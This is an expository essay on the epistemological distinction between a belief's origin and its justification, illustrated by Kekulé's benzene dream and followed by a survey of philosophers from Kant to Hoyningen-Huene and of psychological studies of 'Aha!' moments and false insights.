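# Confusing how a belief arose with whether it is justified

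## How a belief arose and whether it is justified

Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief, makes a basic distinction between how a person came to believe something and whether the belief is justified, which means roughly whether there is good reason to hold it. The two are easy to confuse, and philosophers who disagree about large matters, such as whether the external world exists, often accuse each other of doing so.

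At a celebration in Berlin in 1890, the German chemist August Kekulé described how he had thought of the structure of benzene, a liquid whose molecule has six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms. He said he had been dozing by the fire in Ghent when he saw atoms twisting like snakes, one of which seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out what would follow if the carbon atoms formed a closed ring. The dream explains how the idea came to him, but it isn't evidence that benzene molecules are rings.

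The evidence came from laboratories. Chemists of the 1860s had no instrument that could show them a molecule, so they counted isomers, which are distinct substances whose molecules contain the same atoms in different arrangements. Mike Sutton outlines the argument in the magazine *Chemistry World*. If the carbons stood in a line, replacing one hydrogen atom with a chlorine atom should give two different products, because a position near the end of the line differs from one further in. In a ring all the positions are alike, so there should be only one product, and chemists only ever found one. Replacing two hydrogens in a ring should give three products, depending on how far apart the replacements are, and chemists were starting to find three.

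In *It Began with a Daydream*, the historian of chemistry Alan Rocke dates Kekulé's dream to probably early 1862, if it happened at all. At that time chemists thought they had found two isomers of benzene, two of its close relative toluene, and a member of the same family with only five carbon atoms. Rocke judges that a ring hypothesis could not have survived those supposed facts. During 1863 and 1864 several chemists showed that they were mistakes. By January 1865, when a colleague presented Kekulé's first paper on the subject in Paris, Kekulé could argue for the ring from what chemists then knew. The evidence had shifted from contradicting the idea to supporting it within three years, though the idea's origin was the same throughout.

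The story may not be true. Kekulé's account dates from about 28 years after the night in question, and some historians suspect that he invented or embellished it. *Chemistry in soft focus* (Ball, 2015) cites the chemist John Wotiz, who remarked that nobody has to give footnotes for a dream. Kekulé knew a hexagonal symbol that Auguste Laurent had published in 1854 for a related compound, and an 1861 booklet in which Josef Loschmidt drew the core of the benzene molecule as a large circle, and he might have cited both. Rocke is inclined to trust Kekulé, partly because nobody was contesting his priority in 1890 and he had no need to invent a story, but he admits that no one can document a private mental event or vouch for so old a memory. Even if Kekulé made up the dream, the evidence about benzene from isomer counts would be unchanged. Kekulé seems to have recognized that dreams don't justify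 a theory, since in the same speech he warned his audience against publishing them before the "waking understanding" had tested them.

### Two questions about one claim

For any claim p, one can ask how someone came to accept p and whether p is justified. Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer, whom Aufrecht (2018) quotes in *On the Fall of Reichenbach’s Contexts*, put the distinction this way and hold that the two questions differ in principle for every p.

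An account of how Kekulé came to believe that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring might include the fire, the textbook he was failing to write and the pictures he had seen in other people's publications. A historian would look for all this in letters and memoirs. An account of why the belief is justified is about isomers. A person can know either account thoroughly without knowing the other. By Rocke's figure, anyone who gave carbon four bonds and hydrogen one could draw more than 200 different structures with benzene's formula. Choosing one structure and defending it was harder than thinking of one, and Rocke credits Kekulé with being the first to try.

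The distinction is much older than the dream. In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant borrowed it from lawyers, who separate the question of fact (*quid facti*), or what happened, from the question of right (*quid juris*), or what somebody is entitled to. Kant applied it to concepts rather than beliefs. The English philosopher John Locke had traced how people acquire their concepts through experience, and Kant thought this was useful but answered only the question of fact. For example, experience can teach people that one sort of event usually follows another, but calling the first event the cause of the second means that the second *must* follow. No history of how people acquired the concept of cause from observation could establish their right to use it in that stronger sense, so Kant looked for a different kind of argument. Philosophers have long disputed whether he found one, but later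 writers could use his two questions without settling that dispute.

One of them was the Austrian philosopher Karl Popper. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; German original 1934), Popper uses Kant's two questions to separate the psychology of knowledge from its logic. How someone comes up with a new idea, whether a tune or a theory, may interest psychologists, but Popper calls it "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". Logical analysis can begin only after somebody has put a statement forward. One can then ask whether the statement is testable, what it depends on, and whether it contradicts other statements.

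Popper also thought that there is no logical method of having new ideas, and that passing a test never makes a theory even probable, so the most anyone can say of a successful theory is that it has held up so far. Many people reject one or both of these views and still keep the separation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced its best-known labels, "context of discovery" and "context of justification", in 1938, though George (2012) traces the idea back at least to the logician Gottlob Frege.

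### What it is for a belief to be justified

Justification, which some philosophers call "warrant", is what makes it reasonable to hold a belief. In epistemology, this reasonableness has to do with truth. In Rebus Community's textbook chapter *Epistemic Justification*, a character named Kim holds a belief that comforts her. The comfort might make the belief good for her to have, but it doesn't justify the belief in this sense, because it doesn't make the belief likelier to be true. Justification comes in degrees and does not guarantee truth. A chemist in 1862 who believed that benzene had two isomers was wrong, even though published laboratory work supported his belief.

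The question "Is this belief justified?" has two meanings, which Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, credit Roderick Firth with separating in 1978. A person has propositional justification for a claim when she has good enough grounds for it, even if she believes it for other reasons or doesn't believe it at all. She has doxastic justification when she believes the claim because of those grounds.

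In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri illustrates the difference with two jurors at the trial of a Mr. Mansour. They learn that he had a motive, that he had threatened to kill the victim, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Both conclude that he is guilty, and he is. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, but Miss Not, who has paid just as much attention, believes it because Mansour looks suspicious. Both have propositional justification because they have the same evidence, but only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification. Turri adds that only she knows that Mansour is guilty.

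Turri thinks that even using the right evidence may not be enough for a belief to be justified. A third juror, Miss Improper, reasons from the motive, the threat, the witnesses and the fingerprints, but she accepts that they point to guilt because of a tea-leaf reading. Her belief is based on good evidence but is not doxastically justified, because she relied on the tea leaves to get from that evidence to the verdict.

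These cases slightly blur the line between origin and justification. We can judge whether there is a good case against Mansour without knowing how Miss Not reasoned, but to judge whether *her belief* is justified, we need to know what it is based on. That may depend partly on what caused it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* points out. So the history of a belief can count against the person who holds it without weakening the support for the claim. It is fair to criticize Miss Not for her reasoning, but that criticism would be a very odd reason to acquit Mansour.

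### Two directions of the confusion

People confuse the two questions when they treat a fact about where a claim came from as enough to settle whether the claim is justified. They can do this when arguing for a claim or against it.

The confusion can also work in a claim's favour, when someone believes it because it came to them with force. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, the American psychologist and philosopher William James (1902) lists origins that people have treated as guarantees of religious truth, including immediate intuition, visions, voices and the authority of popes. He accepts that some of these experiences carry an enormous sense of authority while they last, but objects that the rest of life often fails to bear them out. If feeling good could decide the matter, he says, drunkenness would be "the supremely valid human experience". Christian mystics had faced the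 same difficulty long before James. They held that the devil could counterfeit a divine vision, so having a vision did not prove that it came from God, and their advisers came to judge visions by how the visionary behaved afterwards.

Kekulé's letters show the opposite case, in which he had little confidence in a theory that the evidence supported. In January 1865, although the evidence from isomers favored his benzene ring, he was depressed and barely working. He told his friend Adolf Baeyer not to expect much of the new theory, saying that "the good parts are not new, and the new parts not good". Anyone who judged the theory by his confidence that month would have rejected it.

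People are usually accused of the genetic fallacy when they discredit a claim because its origin looks poor. "Genetic" here has its old sense of "to do with origins". Under the full definition, one commits the fallacy by accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from, when the origin has no bearing on its truth. Scalambrino (2018), in *Genetic Fallacy*, classes it as a fallacy of relevance for that reason. An account of a claim's history may be accurate and informative and still not determine whether the claim is true.

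*Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives a clear example. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry quickly pointed out that the idea had come from the Nazis. This history is correct, but it has no bearing on how smoke affects the lungs.

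James's own target was what he called medical materialism. Its practitioners explained Saint Paul's vision on the road to Damascus as a discharge in the brain of an epileptic, and Saint Teresa's religious life as hysteria, and thought this destroyed the spiritual authority of both. James is willing to grant the diagnoses, but he answers that, on psychology's working assumption, every state of mind has some bodily cause, including the atheist's disbelief and the scientist's theories. If a bodily cause were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit every belief, including the diagnosis itself. The medical materialists apply this test only to beliefs they already dislike. James compares them to the dogmatists they think they are refuting, since both treat origin as the test of truth. The critics merely use it "in a destructive instead of an accreditive way".

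This argument seems right, within limits. It works against a critic who only points to a bodily cause, but much less well against one who can show that a particular cause tends to produce false beliefs. James allows for the second critic, since he calls the medical argument illogical unless its user already has a theory connecting specific bodily causes with the worth of the beliefs they produce.

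The same thought is behind his more general point that a judgment about a thing's worth can never be deduced directly from a judgment about its origin, or the reverse. If scholars establish who wrote the books of the Bible, and under what circumstances, nothing follows about whether the Bible is a revelation until one adds a view of what a revelation must be like. A reader who thinks a revelation must be free of human error and passion will probably conclude that the Bible is not one. Another reader, who thinks a revelation need only be a true record of great souls in a crisis, can accept all the scholars' findings and conclude that it is. An argument from origin therefore needs a premise linking origin to worth, which people who offer such arguments tend to leave unstated.

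Sometimes the joining premise is true, and then a belief's origin does bear on its justification. For example, a juror who learns that the witness she relied on is a habitual liar should reconsider her belief. A blanket rule against mentioning origins would forbid this. Klement rejects such a rule in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* and describes several cases in which the causes of a belief are logically relevant to assessing it.

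## Where the line between discovery and justification runs

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discovery, logic of* (1998), Francis Bacon, Descartes and Newton, all founders of modern science, treated their methods of finding truths as their main way of justifying them. Bacon described his method in *Novum Organum* (1620). To learn the nature of heat, for example, an investigator lists hot things in one table and similar things that aren't hot in another, so sunlight goes in the first and moonlight in the second. She compares the tables, refines the result with further trials, and reaches a conclusion about what heat is. In Bacon's view, if she has followed the steps properly, she doesn't need a separate proof.

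Isaac Newton gave similar advice in a passage of the *Opticks* that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Discovery*. He said that investigators should start from experiments and observations, draw general conclusions by induction (reasoning from particular cases to a general rule), and accept only objections that rest on experiments or other certain truths. Newton didn't claim absolute certainty for the results, but he thought them more secure than claims put forward first and then tested by their consequences, which was the method of his Dutch contemporary Christiaan Huygens, as an older version of the entry explains.

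Huygens's method eventually prevailed. In *Values in Science* (2010), Aufrecht summarizes a history of the dispute by the philosopher Larry Laudan, who calls the two sides generators and consequentialists. Consequentialists judge a theory by its predictions, but even if all of them come true, some other theory that nobody has thought of might predict the same things. This objection was serious while generators could promise certainty, but became much less so once people recognized that the generators' methods were fallible too. It also matters what one is trying to justify. A person might arrive at "all gases expand when heated" by heating several gases, but a complicated theory takes more invention. Kekulé had never observed a benzene molecule, so he could not have reached his theory of its structure by generalizing from observed examples.

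If successful predictions justify a theory, its source no longer seems to matter. Testing theories by their consequences separated origin from justification in this way, though more gradually than Laudan's division into two camps suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people proposed consequentialist ideas throughout the eighteenth century, and the earlier methods were more pragmatic than twentieth-century philosophers claimed.

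In 1840 the English scholar William Whewell divided discovery into three steps. The first is a "happy thought", for which nobody can give rules. In the second, the investigator binds the facts together under the new idea, going back and forth between making her measurements more exact and clarifying what the idea implies. In the third, she verifies the result by checking whether it accounts for the known facts, predicts new ones, and covers facts previously explained by a separate hypothesis. If we trust Kekulé's story, the snake was his happy thought, he spent the rest of the night on the binding, and the isomer counts provided the verification.

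Whewell didn't regard happy thoughts as mere luck, because he believed only a prepared mind has them. He compared the accident that prompts one to "the spark which discharges a gun already loaded and pointed". He counted all three steps as discovery: having the happy thought, binding the facts together, and verifying the idea. Later philosophers mostly limited "discovery" to the happy thought, sometimes including the work of developing it, and assigned verification to justification. The binding step is hard to place in this division because Whewell thought that binding the facts together well gives some reason to accept the idea before anyone has tested it.

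### Reichenbach's two contexts

In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) wanted to separate philosophy from psychology. He observed that real thinking, including scientists' thinking, is vague, skips steps and rarely follows the rules of logic. He concluded that no theory of knowledge could be logically complete and also match how people actually think. So he left actual thinking to psychologists and gave philosophers a substitute to study, which he called "rational reconstruction", a term he took from Rudolf Carnap. A rational reconstruction keeps the starting point and conclusion of someone's reasoning but replaces the thinking in between with steps that could be justified.

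Reichenbach illustrated the distinction with a mathematician. He called the way she finds a theorem the "context of discovery" and the way she presents it to the public the "context of justification". He wrote that the published proof is almost a rational reconstruction, but scientists' publications still contain abbreviations and small inexactitudes that a philosopher would remove.

Reichenbach limited how far the philosopher can improve a scientist's reasoning by requiring the reconstruction to correspond to what the scientist actually thought. Aufrecht stresses that this means keeping the mistakes. Any unjustified leap stays in the reconstruction, where it is easier to see. Imre Lakatos, a later philosopher, by contrast wanted historians to omit whatever was irrational by their theory of rationality. Reichenbach's kind of reconstruction would leave out Kekulé's fire and snakes and keep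 his inference from isomers. If he had jumped to the ring without considering other structures, it would have to keep that too.

Aufrecht finds four tasks in the opening pages of Reichenbach's book. Psychologists describe how scientists actually think. Philosophers have the other three tasks. Their descriptive task is to make the rational reconstruction, their critical task is to judge whether the reasoning in it is valid and reliable, and their advisory task is to advise on choices that evidence can't settle. For example, a philosopher can point out that the metric system is more convenient than the imperial one, though it isn't truer. Some of these choices commit scientists to others, as when a physicist who chooses one geometry for space has to accept what follows from it. Reichenbach says the advisory task turns into the critical one if the philosopher only lists the options with their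 consequences and leaves the choice to others.

Most readers have assumed that the context of discovery covers the psychologist's task, and the context of justification all three of the philosopher's. Aufrecht argues that Reichenbach was contrasting psychology only with the descriptive task, so the critical and advisory tasks fall outside both contexts. She points out that he introduces the terms while discussing the descriptive task, moves on to the critical task in the next paragraph, and doesn't use the terms again for more than 300 pages. He then equates the context of justification with rational reconstructions. On this reading, the context of justification is the cleaned-up argument, which a critic examines afterwards.

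This seems to be right about the text, though Aufrecht admits that the result is somewhat anticlimactic. Reichenbach blurred the line by saying that the reconstruction already does part of the critical task, because the philosopher chooses its steps by considering whether they could be justified. García and Ilcic (2024), in *The good old discovery-justification distinction*, also notice that he drew the distinction within the descriptive task, but they don't think this makes the distinction less important to his view that philosophers should assess whether knowledge is valid.

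Aufrecht also reports the historian Don Howard's suggestion that Reichenbach had political reasons for the distinction. One was to answer Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, who held that evidence never fully determines which theory to accept and that politics therefore inevitably plays a part in science. Another was to answer the use of "Jewish science" as a term of abuse in Nazi Germany, which had forced Reichenbach out, by separating the evaluation of a theory from the person who thought of it.

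Later writers used Reichenbach's labels for many other contrasts. In 1987 the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene identified seven versions in the literature. The most relevant here are the contrasts between successive stages of research, between psychology and logic, and between describing and evaluating.

### Successive stages of research

In the simplest version, discovery comes first. Someone has an idea, and then people find out whether it is any good. Research sometimes goes like this, and Kekulé's story nearly fits, though by his account he was already working out the consequences on the night of the dream.

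Theodore Arabatzis, whose work Aufrecht describes, shows how much checking goes on while a discovery is still under way. He studied the discovery of the electron and the Zeeman effect, in which a magnetic field splits the lines in a spectrum. In both cases the investigators justified results as they went along, which gave them clues about what to do next. Arabatzis concludes that discovery and justification are inextricably linked. But his argument depends partly on the word "discover". Nobody can discover something that doesn't exist, so anyone who claims a discovery needs some evidence for it. Aufrecht answers that most defenders of the distinction were talking about having an idea, which requires no evidence. Arabatzis himself accepts that the way a hypothesis first arose can differ from its final justification.

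Friedrich Steinle's example is harder to answer this way. In the eighteenth century, Charles Dufay systematically varied the conditions of his electrical experiments and arrived at the idea of two kinds of electricity. The same experiments gave him both the concept and a reason to accept it. Steinle thinks that justification can be separated from origin only while scientists take their concepts for granted. When the concepts themselves are in question, he says, their history has to be considered.

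Steinle may be right that we need to follow Dufay's experiments to understand what he was claiming. But once we understand the claim, we can still ask whether the experiments support it. Schiemann says in *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts* that people can ask, at every stage of an idea's development, whether it is valid. If so, we have no reason to expect research to divide into a period of discovery and a period of justification. Treating the two as separate stages is wrong as a general account of how science proceeds, but defenders of the distinction don't have to treat them that way.

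### Psychology and logic

Another version of the distinction treats having an idea as a matter for psychology and justifying it as a matter for logic. Popper held a view like this, and Reichenbach came to hold one too. In a 1951 book, Reichenbach described discovery as resembling "irrational guessing" and denied that logic could supply a "discovery machine" to replace the work of a genius. He had been less sure in 1938. Schiemann's *Inductive Justification and Discovery* quotes him as saying then that the way scientists make discoveries corresponds surprisingly well to the principle of induction, even though they surround it with a mythology of instinct and hidden harmony. Reichenbach did not claim to know how they arrived at any particular theory.

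The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson objected in 1958 that people also reason their way *to* hypotheses. The pattern he had in mind, which he took from Charles Sanders Peirce, is called abduction, and it goes as follows:

1. Somebody meets some surprising facts.
2. The facts would not be surprising if a hypothesis of a certain kind were true, since they would follow from it.
3. So there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of that kind.

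For instance, it was surprising that chemists only ever found one product when they replaced a single hydrogen atom in benzene. If all the positions in the molecule were alike, they should find just one. So chemists in the 1860s had good reason to work on structures in which all the positions are alike. This doesn't show that any such structure is correct, and Hanson concludes only that the hypothesis deserves attention.

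The pattern is rather permissive, because many hypotheses can explain the same facts. A ring would explain benzene's six equivalent positions, but so would the triangular prism that another German chemist, Albert Ladenburg, proposed in 1869. Scholars also now widely reject Hanson's main historical example, his claim that Kepler reasoned in this way to the elliptical orbit of Mars.

Hanson may not have been writing about discovery at all. In 1960 he explained that he meant the reasons for suggesting a hypothesis before anyone has tested it, not the processes that bring it to mind. But reasons for taking a hypothesis seriously are a weak kind of justification. In *Why was the logic of discovery abandoned?*, Laudan notes the irony that Hanson, who championed a logic of discovery, offered a method for evaluating hypotheses, while Reichenbach, notorious for excluding discovery from philosophy,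 recommended a form of induction that is plainly a technique for finding regularities.

Hanson still somewhat weakened the contrast between psychology and logic. He showed that there can be good and bad reasons for pursuing an idea before anyone has tested it, so not everything that happens before testing is a psychological accident. But he didn't show that there are rules for having ideas. Someone can believe that the first thought is beyond logic and still accept that much of what happens between that thought and the first test is reasoning.

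Thomas Kuhn challenged the claim that justification is a matter of logic alone. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a body of theory, model solutions and values that their community shares, and judge evidence by its standards. In a scientific revolution they have to choose between paradigms, and Kuhn thought that values such as simplicity and coherence are crucial to the choice. If he is right, a person can't assess the evidence for a theory without relying on some community's standards, and those standards depend partly on the community's history.

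Kuhn's remarks about the distinction take up only a couple of paragraphs of the book. Hoyningen-Huene (2025), in *Pablo Melogno and Thomas Kuhn*, calls them "absolutely enigmatic". He left the most puzzling passage out of his 1987 paper on the distinction and out of his book on Kuhn because he didn't understand it, and tackled it only in 2006. Part of it is clear, though. Kuhn says that he was brought up on distinctions of this kind but found them "extraordinarily problematic" when he tried to apply them to real cases. He came to think that they belong to a theory of knowledge, which like any other theory has to fit the facts, in this case the history of science, so philosophers can't treat them as neutral points of logic to be settled before looking at science.

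García and Ilcic list the three claims that, for Hoyningen-Huene, make up this theory: innovation divides into a phase of discovery and a phase of justification, discovery has no structure that logic could examine, and logical analysis is enough to understand justification. These claims combine the version about stages with the version about psychology and logic, and Kuhn denied all three.

Before Kuhn, a philosopher could reply that if scientists hadn't followed the correct rules of confirmation, this only showed that they had been largely irrational, an attitude described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*. That might sometimes be right, but if most of the best science ever done broke a rule, it seems more likely that the rule is wrong. So Kuhn has a good case that history can count as evidence about standards of justification,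 and the claim that logic alone settles what is justified looks doubtful.

Kuhn still accepted some differences between how an idea arose and whether it is justified. Aufrecht argues that he distinguished a scientist's thought processes from the justification of her theory, and what is from what ought to be, but rejected the separation of logic from values and of philosophy from history. These distinctions are independent, so one could hold that Einstein's private thoughts are irrelevant to whether relativity is justified, and also that anyone who assesses relativity has to rely on values such as simplicity. Many philosophers of the 1960s and 1970s missed this. Hoyningen-Huene recalls that they took Kuhn's opposition to the discovery-justification distinction as a sign that he was too poorly educated in philosophy to be taken seriously.

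### Describing and evaluating

Hoyningen-Huene proposes dropping the stages and the division between psychology and logic, and keeping only the difference between two perspectives. Someone taking the factual perspective asks what happened, including who claimed what and why they came to accept it. Someone taking the evaluative perspective asks whether a claim is true, plausible, reproducible or otherwise in good standing by epistemic norms, which concern knowledge rather than morals or beauty. He calls this the "lean" version and believes that nobody in the debate has attacked it. For example, a historian can ask which personal and political influences led Robert Boyle to accept experiments as evidence for his gas law. Whether the law is justified is a separate question, even if the same person asks both.

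The lean version avoids the objections to the other two. It includes no claim about the order in which things happen, so Dufay's experiments are not a problem for it. It is compatible with Hanson's point that people reason their way to hypotheses, because one can both describe and evaluate their reasoning. It also doesn't specify where the norms of evaluation come from, so it is compatible with Kuhn's view.

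Aufrecht doubts that it is the common core Hoyningen-Huene was looking for, since it doesn't match what Reichenbach meant when he introduced the terms. The table shows where each of Reichenbach's four tasks falls under the two distinctions, on her reading.

| Task | Reichenbach's contexts | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological: describe actual thinking | Discovery | Factual |
| Descriptive: make a rational reconstruction | Justification | A mixture of both |
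| Critical: judge the reconstruction | Neither | Evaluative |
| Advisory: recommend a choice that evidence can't settle | Neither | Neither, though listing what each choice entails is evaluative |

The descriptive task is the awkward one because the philosopher has to report somebody's reasoning faithfully, including the errors, but to decide what to keep, she also needs some idea of what would count as a good reason. Aufrecht concludes that Reichenbach's distinction was not between facts and evaluations, and that one finds fewer points of agreement as one uncovers more meanings of the distinction.

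She is probably right about the history, which counts against the claim that everyone who used the two labels had the same idea in mind. It counts much less against the lean version itself, which she says may well be useful. The descriptive task also doesn't show that the two perspectives are the same. A court reporter who condenses a day of testimony has to judge what is relevant to the verdict, but can do that without reaching one. Of the three versions, the lean one is still a distinction worth making, even if it isn't what everyone meant by the labels.

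The distinction survives partly because it is so limited. It separates the question of how someone came to accept a claim from the question of whether the claim is justified, but it doesn't show that the answer to the first is irrelevant to the second. Schiemann makes the same point about the older contrast between genesis and validity, from which Reichenbach's distinction descends. A claim's origin doesn't settle whether the claim is legitimate, but people may still refer to its origin when they try to settle that question.

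Newton and Huygens could both have accepted the lean version of the distinction. Newton would have agreed that describing how he reached a proposition is different from saying that it is secure, but he thought that the right steps make it secure. To argue with him, Huygens would have needed a view about which methods can be trusted, and the distinction doesn't supply one. The same goes for reliabilists today, who think that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs.

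Even a thorough consequentialist may have to look at origins. The philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik, as Aufrecht reports, argues that scientists usually test a theory against its available rivals and not directly against nature, so a test can show at most that one theory is better than the others on offer. Her example is research on why people differ in spatial ability. Some researchers pointed to hormones before birth and others to how the brain divides work between its two halves, but all assumed that men are generally better at spatial tasks and that the cause is biological. Even fair tests could only favor an explanation that shared those assumptions. When judging how much confidence that explanation deserves, it therefore helps to ask where the candidates came from.

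## What produces the feeling of certainty

Felt certainty, the experience of being sure, is often part of a belief's history. It differs from having good grounds, and people can have either without the other. In January 1865, Kekulé had good grounds for his benzene ring but little confidence in it. Feeling certain without good grounds probably causes more trouble, because someone who feels certain has little incentive to look for grounds.

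Psychologists have closely studied the feeling of certainty in moments of insight, or "Aha!" moments, when an answer suddenly seems clear. Solvers often can't say what steps led to the answer, but it feels right, and they have to decide whether to trust it.

In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) suggest that an "Aha!" is a judgment people infer from cues, including how quickly an answer came and how pleasant it was to find. They compare this with how people judge their own memories. Someone who wants to know whether she will remember a word tomorrow can't measure her memory directly, so she relies on cues, such as how easily the word comes to mind now. Her judgment is only as good as those cues. Ease is a fairly good guide to memory but a worse guide to whether she has understood a difficult passage, and people judge their understanding much less accurately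 than their memory.

To identify the cues, Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, showed 70 students clips of 37 magic tricks and asked them to work out how the magician did each one. After each solution, students rated from 0 to 100 how much it had felt like an "Aha!" moment. They also rated how pleasant, sudden and surprising it was, and how relieved, certain and eager for the next trick they felt. Nobody told them whether they were right. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty each helped predict the "Aha!" rating for both right and wrong solutions, and faster solutions tended to get higher ratings.

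The results for suddenness and certainty are a little less informative than they look, because the instructions described an "Aha!" as a sudden solution that one feels fairly confident about. The instructions didn't mention pleasure, which was the strongest predictor. But people could easily feel pleasure at finding an answer whether or not it is right.

### Why the feeling is often right

Famous discoveries make insight look very reliable, but people rarely tell stories about flashes of insight that led nowhere. In Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, the psychologist Carola Salvi said that faith in insights might be a fallacy that comes from reporting only the successes.

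Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) counted wrong answers as well as right ones in the four experiments reported in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*. They used anagrams, picture-and-word puzzles called rebuses, degraded images that people had to recognize, and remote associates problems, in which the solver sees three words, such as "sleeping", "bean" and "trash", and looks for a fourth that goes with each of them ("bag"). Participants reported whether each answer had come by insight or by step-by-step analysis. The insight answers were more often correct in all four experiments. In a test with a limit of 15 seconds per puzzle, 93.7% of insight answers were correct, compared with 78.3% of analytic ones, according to Big Think's *'A-ha!' Moments vs. Analysis*.

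Other puzzles produced much lower figures. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, gave more than 400 people three kinds of word puzzle. On remote associates, the average participant got 63% of insight answers right and 38% of analytic ones. The figures were 63% and 34% on LocBond, and 38% and 19% on TriBond. Insight answers were more accurate than analytic ones on all three puzzles, but on TriBond they were still usually wrong, despite being twice as likely to be right.

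Salvi and colleagues think insight has the advantage because an insight enters awareness only when the unconscious work is complete, whereas someone analyzing a puzzle can stop halfway and guess. In support, they found that people who failed by analysis were relatively more likely to give a wrong answer than to run out of time. Threadgold, Marsh and Ball (2018), in *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles*, add that time limits encourage such guesses. If this is right, insight does better in these experiments partly because the analytic answers include hurried guesses. The results don't show that insight is more reliable than a careful argument that someone has had time to check.

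Still, the feeling does carry information. In *Insight and the selection of ideas*, Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues (2023) propose that people use it as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, for judging which ideas to trust. They call this the Eureka heuristic. People need it because many ideas come from processes they can't observe, which leaves them no steps to check. On this theory, the feeling of insight reflects how well a new idea fits with what the person already knows and with the situation. It works somewhat like hunger, which signals a need for food but gives no information about how digestion works. The feeling draws the person's attention to the idea, and the person can then act on it without stopping to analyze it. Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that dopamine sets how much weight the brain gives the new idea.

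The theory predicts that stronger feelings go with better answers. Laukkonen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants squeezed a device that measures grip strength whenever they had an "Aha!" moment. They squeezed harder during more intense insights, and the harder they squeezed, the more likely they were to be right.

The theory also predicts when the feeling will mislead. If a person's existing beliefs are mostly true, an idea that fits them is more likely to be true. If those beliefs are false, an idea that fits them will produce the same feeling, and the person can't tell the difference from the feeling alone.

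### Whether the feeling marks a change of view

A theory from the Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century gives a different reason for trusting insight. They thought that insight happens through restructuring, in which the solver starts with a mistaken picture of the problem, gets stuck, and then suddenly sees it differently, and the answer follows. If the "Aha!" feeling marked this change, it would be a sign that the solver had come to understand the problem, and it should be strongest in people who start with a mistaken picture and correct it.

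Wiley and Miller tested this with 377 psychology students and four puzzles. In one, students had to turn a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three. In another, they had to make a matchstick fish face the other way. In the other two, they had to correct a false matchstick equation by moving one stick. The students wrote down the first move that occurred to them, spent up to three minutes on each puzzle, and then rated from 1 to 5 how much their solution had felt like an "Aha!" moment.

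Correct solutions got higher average ratings than wrong ones on every puzzle (3.60 versus 2.25 on the coin triangle, for example). But the highest ratings came from students whose first move was right. On the coin and fish puzzles, students who started wrong and recovered gave higher ratings than those who never found the answer. On the two equations, their ratings were no higher.

This counts against the Gestalt account of the feeling and fits better with the idea that people infer it from ease and pleasure. The test isn't decisive because, as Wiley and Miller point out, a student might have changed her view of the puzzle before writing down a move. Correct solutions after a wrong first move were also rare on some puzzles. The coin triangle had only 12, compared with 78 after a right first move.

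In *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues (2026) asked students to solve word puzzles and to list members of categories, such as fruits or green things. In the 64 students they analyzed, "Aha!" moments were as strong for items on a list as for solutions to puzzles, though the small sample could have missed a modest difference. Remembering that a mango is a fruit doesn't require a new view of anything, and it seems that an item can produce the "Aha!" feeling just by coming to mind after a pause.

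### How the feeling arises without the truth

The mathematician Yitang Zhang recalled knowing at once that his idea about the gaps between prime numbers would work, but it took him months to prove it. The mathematician John Nash believed during his mental illness that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. Asked why, he replied that such ideas "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) quotes Nash as a possible example of the Eureka heuristic failing.

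False insights are also common in people who aren't ill. In Danek and Wiley's experiment with magic tricks, correct solutions had an average "Aha!" rating of 66.5 and wrong ones 52.3, so the feeling was informative. But the tricks were hard, and students proposed 1,124 wrong solutions and only 654 correct ones. Of the wrong solutions, 417 (37%) were rated above the average for correct ones. Even if all 654 correct solutions had been rated that high, 39% of the answers with such high ratings would have been wrong. The true share must have been higher, because the correct solutions can't all have been above their own average. When most answers are wrong, many of those that feel right will be wrong too, even if the feeling is a reasonably good guide.

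*Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to cause false insights deliberately. 150 students first studied a list of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solved four anagrams. One was a lure that looked like a scrambled version of "gardener", but its solution was "endanger". The other three were anagrams of a word from the list, a related word that wasn't on it, and an unrelated word.

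Students had false insights, meaning wrong answers with an "Aha!" moment, on 37% of the lures and on only 7% to 9% of the other anagrams. These differences are very large, at 1.49 to 1.73 times the typical spread of the scores (a measure called Cohen's *d*). Students rated false insights as slightly weaker than true ones, at 5.81 out of 10 compared with 6.12, but this gap is too small to have helped them much in telling the two apart.

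A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the two parts of the trick separately and together. Participants had false insights on 24% of lures when they had studied related words and the lure also looked like the wrong answer. The rate was 12% with related words but randomly scrambled letters, and 7% or 9% without related words. The misleading list and the misleading appearance therefore worked mainly in combination. Both cues are normally sensible to rely on, since a word that fits the context and resembles the letters on the screen is usually the right one.

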